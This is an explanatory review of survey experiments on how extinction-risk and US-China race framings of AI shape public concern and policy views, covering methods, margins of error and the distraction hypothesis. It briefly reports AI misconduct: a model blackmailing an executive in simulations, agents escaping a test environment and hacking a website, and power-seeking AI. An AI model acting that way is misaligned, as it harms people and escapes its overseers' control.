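# Experimental evidence on how AI fear and race framings affect public judgment

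## What do people claim about urgent AI messages, and how can a survey test the claims?

Research on AI framing examines how the way artificial intelligence (AI) is presented affects what the public believes about it and wants governments to do. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. Much of the interest is in urgent messages, such as warnings that AI could end humanity or that a rival country will build it first. Campaigners, company heads and politicians use these messages, and critics make confident claims about how they affect audiences. These claims are about cause and effect, so researchers can test them by showing different messages to different people and comparing their survey answers.

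### Extinction, race and distraction

An extinction-risk appeal is a message that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an early one, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a blunter appeal on 8 September 2026, when he posted on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later, Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

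A race frame presents AI development as a contest with a rival country, usually the United States against China. The US government's July 2025 strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with the claim that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he answered that the United States leads China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

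Some critics complain that urgent AI messages distract from present harms. The subheading of Richard Seymour's Jacobin piece, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), includes the charge that an "extinction fantasy" draws attention from damage AI is already doing. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru on tech leaders who advertise superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". A survey of the public can't settle the part of this complaint that concerns what executives talk about and which rules they manage to avoid. It can test the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of future AI catastrophe lowers concern about harms AI causes now.

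Political scientists call this sort of selective stress emphasis framing. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people may judge differently depending on whether a description brings free speech or public safety to mind. Druckman also mentions disease policies described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Those two descriptions can be logically equivalent, a purer kind of framing that is rare in arguments about AI. An extinction-risk appeal usually also gives readers information, such as the fact that prominent AI scientists fear extinction. An experiment that compares the appeal with no message therefore measures the effects of emphasis and information together. In a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) titled *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) examine how much political frames matter in general and reach the conclusion given in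 the title.

### Four predictions

The distraction hypothesis predicts displacement, meaning that people who have just read an extinction-risk appeal will report less concern about, say, biased hiring software than similar people who have not. The wording of the question matters because concern is different from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in the June 2025 survey of five countries that it draws on, the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If researchers ask for a ranking, extinction can only move up when something else moves down, so displacement appears even if concern about the other issue has not fallen. A fair test therefore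 has people rate each concern separately.

A message backfires when it moves people in the opposite direction to the one it argues for. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and that defensive people minimize or reject what they have heard, so most of the public will probably dismiss a message as stark as "everyone dies". Such a dismissal would count as backfire only if people came away less worried than if they had never read the message, not if they simply kept their earlier beliefs. Forlini predicted that Coxon's post was more likely to create anxiety than change. That could happen without any backfire if people became worried but didn't act.

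Polarization here means that a message moves political groups further apart than they already were. A warning about AI could do this because voters who take their cue from party leaders may interpret the same appeal differently. In the September 2026 exchanges reported by ABC7 San Francisco, for example, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for bringing up the dangers, while Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, called for slowing development.

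Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted industry leaders in one room but added that "we don't need everybody to panic right now". Remarks like that suggest a further worry, that alarm crowds out deliberation by making people less likely to seek information, weigh trade-offs or consider opposing arguments. Researchers can observe some of this directly by recording whether respondents open an article from the other side, how long they stay on it, and how many reasons against their own view they can write down. The prediction could easily be wrong, because alarm might just as well lead people to look for more information.

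### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages or wordings, then ask everyone the same questions. The control group sees no message or one on an unrelated subject. The treatment effect is the difference between the average answer of people who saw the message being tested and that of the control group.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter from a survey of Americans that predates ChatGPT, is a useful example of the procedure. Every respondent first read a short introduction, according to which leading analysts believe that an AI arms race between the United States and China is beginning. Some then went straight to the questions. Others read one of three short news articles:

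- an argument for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official;
- a warning that an arms race could raise the risk of catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Finally, everyone rated two statements, which served as the outcome questions. One was in favor of spending more on military AI even if that worsened the arms race, and the other was in favor of cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

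Random assignment lets researchers test whether a message changes people's answers. Outside a survey, people who read a viral post about extinction probably differ from those who scroll past it, and many were already worried. When a computer randomly decides who reads which message, the groups are alike on average in age, party, prior worry and everything the survey didn't measure. Any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the message.

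But the measured effect of a frame depends on what the control group read. In the arms-race experiment, the control group also read the introduction, which is itself a race frame. The treatment effects therefore show what an article adds for people who have just heard that a race is on, which may be less than it would add for people who had heard nothing. Comparing two frames with each other also leaves the effect of each one unclear. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment inside a nationally representative survey, people who read a "social progress" frame supported AI more than people who read a "Pandora's box" frame. That contrast alone could mean that hope raised support, that fear lowered it, or both. A group that read neither frame would make it possible to distinguish these explanations.

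Two safeguards come up repeatedly in this literature. One is preregistration, in which researchers file a public plan of their hypotheses, outcome questions, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Without it, they can measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect. If a message has no effect and the twenty outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test.

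The other safeguard is a check on attention. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) explains that inattentive respondents may shrink the measured effect. If an article raises concern by 5 points among those who read it, and one respondent in five skips it, the measured effect is 4 points. Nelson and colleagues ran the classic experiment on the Klan rally in 1997, giving each respondent a news article in one of two frames. Berinsky and colleagues repeated it in 2014 with several questions designed to catch people who were not reading.

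### What other designs can show

In a before-and-after study, people answer the same questions before and after they see a message. Their answers may change for reasons other than the message. If one poll were taken the week before Coxon's post and another the week after, comparing them could not separate the effect of the post from that of other news. Around the same time, as Forlini recounts, OpenAI's head of research published an essay of concerns about AI, and the public had recently learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the Hugging Face website. Within a single survey, only minutes pass between the two measurements, but people may still change their answers because they can guess from the repeated question what the researchers are looking for. The before-measure is most useful inside an experiment. *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic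 Framing in Visualization Text* (2026) recorded participants' mood and support for gun control before they saw the framed text. Knowing each person's starting point lets researchers check that the groups were similar at the start and estimate the effect more precisely.

In a MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) test, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from a small set. Trippenbach and colleagues used it in October 2025 to test 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, so a given message came up a little over three times per person. The method is good at separating messages that people would all rate "fairly convincing" on an ordinary scale. But it gives only a relative ranking, so all 18 messages could have been persuasive, or none of them. For example, the mental health messages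 had an average score of about zero once the researchers set aside one unpopular message, which means only that people chose the remaining two as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues call the exercise experimental validation, and the messages shown together were selected at random. However, they describe no control group, and respondents judged which messages would move them to act, which isn't the same as acting.

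In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their approval moment by moment as they hear a message. Campaign consultants like dial tests because they can identify the sentence at which approval fell, either across the whole audience or among one party's supporters. But approval is a poor measure of persuasion, because a person may hate hearing that AI could cause extinction and still come to believe it.

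A forced-choice question makes respondents choose between two stated options, such as safety rules and a lead over China. It shows how people split, under that wording, when they must give something up. But it hides anyone who wants both, because they can pick only one. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, people rated statements about cooperation with China and military investment separately. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, and 29% of those who favored cooperation also favored more military investment. Each option in a forced choice also has its own emphasis, so a single result can't show how much of the split is due to phrasing. Pollsters can find out by randomly assigning respondents to one of two phrasings, which makes the poll a survey experiment.

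### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers recruit 1,800 people, half of them supporters of Party A and half of Party B. They randomly assign 450 people from each party to read an appeal about extinction risk, and the other 900 read nothing about AI. Everyone then rates their concern about human extinction and about biased hiring software separately, and can open an article that argues against the appeal. The control column shows the answers of the people who didn't read the appeal, and each column to its right shows a different possible result for those who did.

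| Invented figures, % | Control | Displacement | Backfire | Polarization | Less deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about extinction, Party A | 50 | 58 | 44 | 58 | 58 |
| Very concerned about extinction, Party B | 40 | 48 | 34 | 36 | 48 |
| Very concerned about biased hiring, Party A | 60 | 53 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Very concerned about biased hiring, Party B | 50 | 43 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
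| Opened the opposing article, everyone | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 21 |

Under displacement, concern about extinction rises by 8 points and concern about hiring falls by 7. Both changes matter, because if concern about hiring fell while concern about extinction stayed the same, it would be odd to say that one worry had pushed out the other. Under backfire, a message meant to raise concern about extinction lowers it by 6 points. In the last column, the appeal persuades people, but they also become less willing to look at the other side.

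The polarization column gives the increase in the gap between the parties. They are 10 points apart in the control group and 22 points apart in the message group, so the message increased polarization by 12 points. The average for the whole sample barely moves, from 45% to 47%, and a researcher who looked only at the average would probably report that the appeal did little. Polarization can also increase when both parties move in the same direction. If the appeal raised concern by 14 points in Party A and by 2 in Party B, the gap would also grow by 12 points.

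### How precise the answer is

Any sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error is how large a chance difference to allow for. With 900 people in each group and answers near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/900 + 0.25/900), or about 4.6 percentage points.

To measure polarization, researchers subtract the effect in Party B from the effect in Party A. Each effect is itself a difference between two percentages, so the calculation uses four percentages, each based on 450 people. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(4 × 0.25/450), or about 9.2 points, exactly double the earlier margin of 4.6. Reducing it to 4.6 would require four times as many people, 7,200 instead of 1,800. Weighting a sample to match the population usually widens these margins somewhat.

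"No significant effect" does not mean "no effect". If a study of this size estimates that the appeal lowers concern about biased hiring by 1 point, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 3.6. That result can't rule out the 5-point distraction a critic might suspect. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 1.4 points, and the same estimate would rule out a fall that large. Intervals for party differences are often wide, so a null result for them is often less informative.

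A common mistake is to conclude that an appeal works only on one party because its effect is significant in that party and not in the other. In the polarization column, Party A rises by 8 points and Party B falls by 4, and the margin for an effect within one party is about 6.5. Party A has clearly moved, but Party B may not have moved at all, so the data would not establish a backfire there. The 12-point difference between the parties does exceed its margin of 9.2. If Party B had instead risen by 4 points, the effect would still be significant only in Party A, but the two effects would differ by just 4 points, well within the 9.2-point margin, and the data would give no good reason to think the parties had responded differently.

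## Do warnings of AI catastrophe change what people believe?

A warning about AI catastrophe can change how likely people think the catastrophe is, how much they worry about it, or what they want governments to do. It can change one of these without changing the others. Someone who raises their estimate of extinction from 1% to 5% may feel no more worried than before, and someone who already wants strict rules can't show increased support when asked about them.

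Researchers have tested warnings ranging from a single sentence to a packet of three articles. The longer warnings produced larger and clearer changes, but the studies that used them had the weakest designs because they compared readers with their own earlier answers instead of with a control group.

### One sentence about the end of humanity

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by James Bingaman and three colleagues at the University of Delaware, compared people who read the hopeful frame or the "Pandora's box" frame with a control group that read neither. The experiment was part of an online survey of 1,936 American adults that ran from 17 to 27 March 2020.

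Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that some say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Another read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third group read both sentences in random order, and the control group read only the definition. Respondents then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favor).

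| Text after the definition | People | Average support for AI, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

The warning lowered support by 0.09 points, and the hopeful sentence raised it by the same amount. Neither change was statistically significant. Based on the spread of answers, the 95% margin of error for the warning's effect is about 0.12 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.03. That rules out a large effect but not a small one. Only the 0.18-point gap between the two frames was statistically significant, and it was less than a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers are spread).

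Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures beside the text. Some people saw no picture, and others saw virtual assistants, friendly-looking robots, or the murderous AIs of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures alone made no clear difference, but they changed the effect of the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence.

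That half-point gap probably exaggerates how much the combination of text and picture matters, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, each seen by about 120 people. Even if neither text nor pictures had any effect, chance alone would put roughly 0.3 points between the highest and lowest groups. The interaction between text and picture did pass a significance test that allows for this.

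Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the sentence about the end of humanity may have had little effect because it was so brief. They also cite research on nanotechnology in which frames worked better when they named risks to individuals. Another possible reason is that many people already had the worry it raised. According to *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the same survey, more than half of Americans said they worried that AI might eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Most Americans also supported developing AI, so at least some people held both views. Reminding them of the danger would not necessarily reduce their support much.

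The experiment can't show whether the sentence made extinction seem more likely, because the researchers measured only its effect on support. The sentence also mentioned unspecified dangers and disrupted lives, so the researchers could not have attributed even a clear effect to the mention of extinction alone.

### Three articles about catastrophe

An article has room for named experts, reasons and incidents that a sentence leaves out. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen published an experiment in 2025, *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* as a reason to expect that text about the risks of AI can shape opinion. They then tested much heavier exposure to such text.

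Their main interest was in anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". They gave people explanatory articles about AI with or without such language and found little or no difference in how opinions changed. A result like that could simply mean that nobody changes their mind during a survey. To check, they assigned another 100 people to a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published pieces:

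- an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, which covers AI systems whose goals drift and which seek power;
- a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who left Google and warned of the danger ahead;
- a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive by threatening to reveal an affair.

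The packet was far stronger than the "Pandora's box" sentence. One passage warned that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" and called for immediate action. Hou and colleagues excluded readers who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 97 people. All of them lived in the United States and had no background in computer science. The researchers had recruited them between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

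Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the first hypothesis is that readers' views changed, and the second is that they did not. A factor of 10 in favor of a change means the answers were ten times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

| What people judged, before and after the Doomsday packet | Result |
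|---|---|
| AI's overall impact on society | Less positive (factor of 147,324 for a change) |
| How well testing can make AI safe | Less confident (37 for a change) |
| Whether humans could lose control of AI | Inconclusive |
| Whether AI will replace human workers | Little or no change (7 for no change) |
| How responsible users are for harm | Little or no change (5 for no change) |
| How responsible developers are for harm | Little or no change (3 for no change) |

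Readers clearly came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The very large factor in the first row measures the strength of the evidence for that change, not its size. But with only 97 readers, a factor that high is possible only if the average change was at least about half a standard deviation of the individual changes.

The inconclusive result matters more for the question of belief because loss of control is the closest of these outcomes to what an extinction-risk appeal claims. Three articles on AI catastrophe did not clearly change agreement with statements such as "humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems." The articles may have had no effect on this belief, or 97 people may have been too few to detect one.

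Hou and colleagues' questions add to the uncertainty. To avoid repetition, they asked different questions before and after the reading about loss of control, safety testing and responsibility, and everyone answered them in the same order. If the later questions about safety testing described harder problems than the earlier ones, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. This wouldn't bias their main analysis, which compares people who read the anthropomorphic and plain articles, because both groups answered the same two sets of questions. But it could bias a comparison of Doomsday readers' own answers before and after reading. The result for societal impact is more reliable, since that was a single question.

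### What a missing control group costs

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* gives the most direct estimate of how warnings affect the perceived probability of catastrophe. It summarizes research by Alexia Georgiadis at the Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. By April 2023 the Observatory had run ten surveys of 50 people each, with American and Dutch adults recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions about human extinction, read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI, and answered again. The videos included a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race and a compilation called Elon Musk's "last warning". The articles came from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

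Before seeing the media item, people estimated, on average, a 13.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Afterwards, the average estimate was 20.3%, a rise of 6.8 percentage points. The rise was 4.8 points larger for videos than for articles.

The Observatory also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counted awareness as raised if someone moved AI up the list or added it for the first time. By that measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% across surveys.

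These changes are large compared with those in the Delaware experiment, but without a control group, nobody can tell how much of them the media items caused. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, or given a different number simply because they had thought about the question for longer. A control group that answered twice, with an unrelated article in between, would have measured at least the effect of that extra thought. If its average had risen from 13.5% to 16.5%, for example, the media items would account for 3.8 points instead of 6.8.

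The scoring of the lists makes the problem worse. A person who moved AI up the list counted as a success, while a person who moved it down counted as no effect, so random changes alone could produce a positive success rate. The survey also asked everyone for the probability of extinction from AI, and that question alone could have reminded people to put AI on their second list. A control group would have revealed both problems.

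An average also doesn't show how many people changed their estimates. An average rise of 6.8 points could mean that most people raised their estimate a little, or that one person in ten raised it by 68 points and everyone else kept theirs the same.

The comparison between videos and articles is somewhat more reliable. Everyone answered the questions twice, so a general tendency to give higher numbers the second time can't easily explain why the videos had a larger effect. But only the videos featured Musk and Hawking, so the difference may owe as much to the speakers' fame as to the video format.

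The percentages may not express settled beliefs either. In a discussion of the results, the Existential Risk Observatory said that when it asked people to list three possible causes of extinction, over 90% named nothing related to AI or robots. They typically listed threats such as climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic. Yet when the Observatory asked for a number, people on average gave AI more than a one-in-eight chance of ending humanity within a century. Many of them had probably never considered the question, and a number made up on the spot is easy to revise ten minutes later. The worry that more than half of Americans reported in 2020 may be similar, since people can sincerely agree that something worries them without ever bringing it up themselves.

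There are larger experiments with randomly assigned texts. In three of them, political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the distraction hypothesis by showing headlines about catastrophic AI risk to some of their more than 10,000 participants.

### Does it matter how soon the danger comes?

Strictly speaking, an urgent message says that something will happen soon, though people often call any alarming message urgent. "AI could kill us all" is alarming. Jacob Coxon's post was also urgent, because it added "by the end of the decade". To measure the date's effect, researchers have to keep the danger the same and change only the timing.

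Timing may matter because, according to construal level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, which can affect how they weigh advantages against disadvantages. Choi (2024) applied this idea to AI in *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*, an online experiment that paired different time frames with news coverage of both AI's benefits and its harms. Balanced coverage is a sensible way to study timing in ordinary journalism, but it is less like a warning, because an article that moves AI's effects into the near future brings the benefits closer along with the harms.

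Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a purely threatening forecast, although the threat was unemployment and not extinction. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the main results of their experiment with 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to read a text that predicted job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the texts, experts expected machines to replace a wide range of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. They ran the survey in March 2024, so the shortest timeline put the job losses less than three years away.

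In general, the shorter timelines did not detectably increase people's concern about losing jobs to AI or their support for retraining programs, limits on automation, or a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecasts and compared them with the control group, they found slightly more concern about unemployment caused by technology, but still no change in policy preferences.

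Sample size explains part of the contrast. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them could easily miss a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Pooling the three forecast groups gives about 1,830 people to compare with the control group, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, campaigners could weaken a warning by giving it a near date. But a significant effect for 2060 and not for 2026 doesn't establish that the two dates had different effects, just as an effect in one party and not in the other doesn't establish polarization.

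Menon and Zhang also asked people when they expected AI to take over their own jobs and other people's. The answers barely depended on which forecast people had read, and the two researchers call Americans' beliefs about the risk of automation "stubborn". If people who read the 2026 forecast did not believe it, the experiment never produced a group that thought the danger was close. The experiment is good evidence that one short text with an early date doesn't alarm people, but much weaker evidence of how people would react if they became convinced that the date was right.

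Readers might be easier to convince now than in March 2024, because many have since seen AI do a colleague's work. A predicted date for extinction may also affect people differently from a predicted date for unemployment, since people who expect to lose their job in 2030 can retrain or save but have no equivalent way to prepare for the end of humanity.

### From belief to policy

Menon and Zhang's pooled result is the clearest case of the three outcomes not changing together, because concern rose while policy support and the expected date stayed roughly the same. As they note, a larger literature finds that making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

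One possible reason is that people judge a policy on more than the size of the problem. A universal basic income is expensive and politically contentious, so people can become more worried about automation and still oppose it. Similarly, Existential Risk Observatory's participants rated extinction from AI as more likely after the media items, but the share who endorsed military involvement in AI development did not rise. People who have become more afraid of AI may well think the military is the worst institution to have it.

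The Observatory also found that people whose awareness had risen widely endorsed a role for government in regulating AI. This doesn't establish that the warnings built support for regulation, because those people may have favored it already. People who are easily persuaded of a danger may also be more inclined to favor government action, so looking only at those whose awareness rose doesn't allow a fair comparison. Researchers would have to compare everyone who saw the warning, whether or not it raised their awareness, with everyone who did not.

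In some of these experiments, the policy questions also didn't match the warning well. The Delaware score combined support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it. In the same survey, most Americans favored regulating AI, most supported developing it and few wanted a ban. Someone persuaded by the "Pandora's box" sentence to demand stricter rules could therefore have given the same three answers as before, leaving the score unchanged. Hou and colleagues asked who is responsible when AI causes harm and how well safety testing works, but not which laws people wanted. Warnings of extinction are usually meant to build support for safety rules or slower development, and they could do so even if they have little or no effect on support for a ban or a basic income.

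## Do extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms?

An extinction warning that persuades people could also make them care less about AI's present harms. In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors' complaint that the idea of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

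*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from the editorial and from critics such as Timnit Gebru. On this account, talk of extinction feeds hype and gives technology executives a leading voice in policy, which they use to argue for regulating themselves. Companies and politicians then concentrate on systems that don't exist yet and give less attention to biased decisions or invasions of privacy.

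*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the most forceful recent case that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Cigarette companies in the 1950s answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead point to a far larger future danger, which makes today's discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. In September 2023, while the act was being negotiated, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies. A few months later, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the act. That sequence is consistent with a successful distraction, but also with ordinary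 lobbying over costs and competitiveness, which might have weakened the act even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The usual reply is that people can worry about both present harms and extinction. Price points out that responsible AI governance has to address short-term and long-term risks together. In their 2023 *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that the two worries may reinforce each other, because thinking about how AI could end humanity means considering many smaller ways it could go wrong. They also doubt that frightening people is a good way for a company to avoid regulation, since frightened voters and politicians tend to want more of it.

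Addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk can involve trade-offs. Removing biased text from training data may reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction, and a law that applies only to some future level of capability would not regulate current products. Whether extinction warnings have drawn attention away from present harms is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whose attention is measured.

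### The public, journalists and legislators

Kayser-Bril's complaint is mainly about politicians and journalists. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) also see damage to regulation, because they think speculation about extreme outcomes gets in the way of tackling AI's harms. A University of Washington press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, also blames reporters who invite predictions of disaster. A survey of citizens might not detect any of this damage, because people could remain just as worried about biased hiring software even if newspapers stopped covering it and legislators dropped a bill about it.

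The best available evidence on journalists is a count of articles. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned negative impacts of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. That share was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

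Extinction did not dominate the news about AI's dangers. Even if every article that mentioned it had replaced one about a present harm, the replaced articles would have made up about 7% of the coverage, and many of the articles that mentioned extinction probably discussed present harms too. However, an average over almost three years can hide a few months in 2023 when extinction was mentioned far more often, and counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. The count also doesn't show what editors would have published otherwise.

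The nearest evidence on legislators comes from an experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, randomly varying the message. Some legislators received a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group, and expert information raised it by 28%. Legislators were as interested in AI's ethical effects as in its economic ones.

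That shows some legislators are interested in present harms, but none of the emails warned of extinction. To test whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, researchers could send one to half the legislators and then see whether that half was less likely to open a later email about facial recognition.

Swoboda and colleagues look instead at what politicians did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples make it hard to argue that extinction warnings stopped politicians from acting on present harms. They are weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many more bills on present harms would have passed without the warnings. One of the paper's seven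 authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and so has a stake in the answer.

### Three experiments on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that directly tested whether extinction warnings reduce public concern about AI's present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants, all recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

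Each experiment had four groups. The control group read nothing, and the others each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms it causes now, and the third about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

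Participants then rated statements about existential risks, benefits, and present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this "capability" question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be. So in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They asked all three questions in the third experiment.

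People were already more worried about present harms. In the third experiment, they rated existential risks well below present harms on both capability and likelihood, but about equal on impact. It is odd to rate the impact of a threat to humanity's existence about the same as that of misinformation, and this suggests that many people judged each item separately.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The 95% intervals are approximations calculated from the published effects and P values. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Where the published P value is 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with it.

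| Rating after extinction headlines | Experiment | Scale | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
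| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not generally make present harms seem smaller. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, and on the five-point capability scale, ratings of present harms rose between half and two-thirds as much as ratings of existential risks. This offers some support for the idea that worries about AI reinforce each other. The support is not strong, because the capability question was the one Hoes and Gilardi distrusted, and the clearer results for likelihood and capability weakened when they repeated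 the experiment.

### The one result that points to distraction

In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. A critic of extinction warnings would predict this, since job losses may look minor to someone who has been reading about human extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi treat the result as a trend rather than a significant effect because they adjusted their P values for the 69 hypotheses they had preregistered across the three experiments. The adjustment raised the P value from below 0.005 to 0.051, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

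This kind of adjustment reduces the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. It also makes a real distraction effect easier to dismiss, so it is less helpful when the conclusion is that there is no effect. If there had been only two experiments, the 0.42-point fall would have been a good reason to doubt the paper's title.

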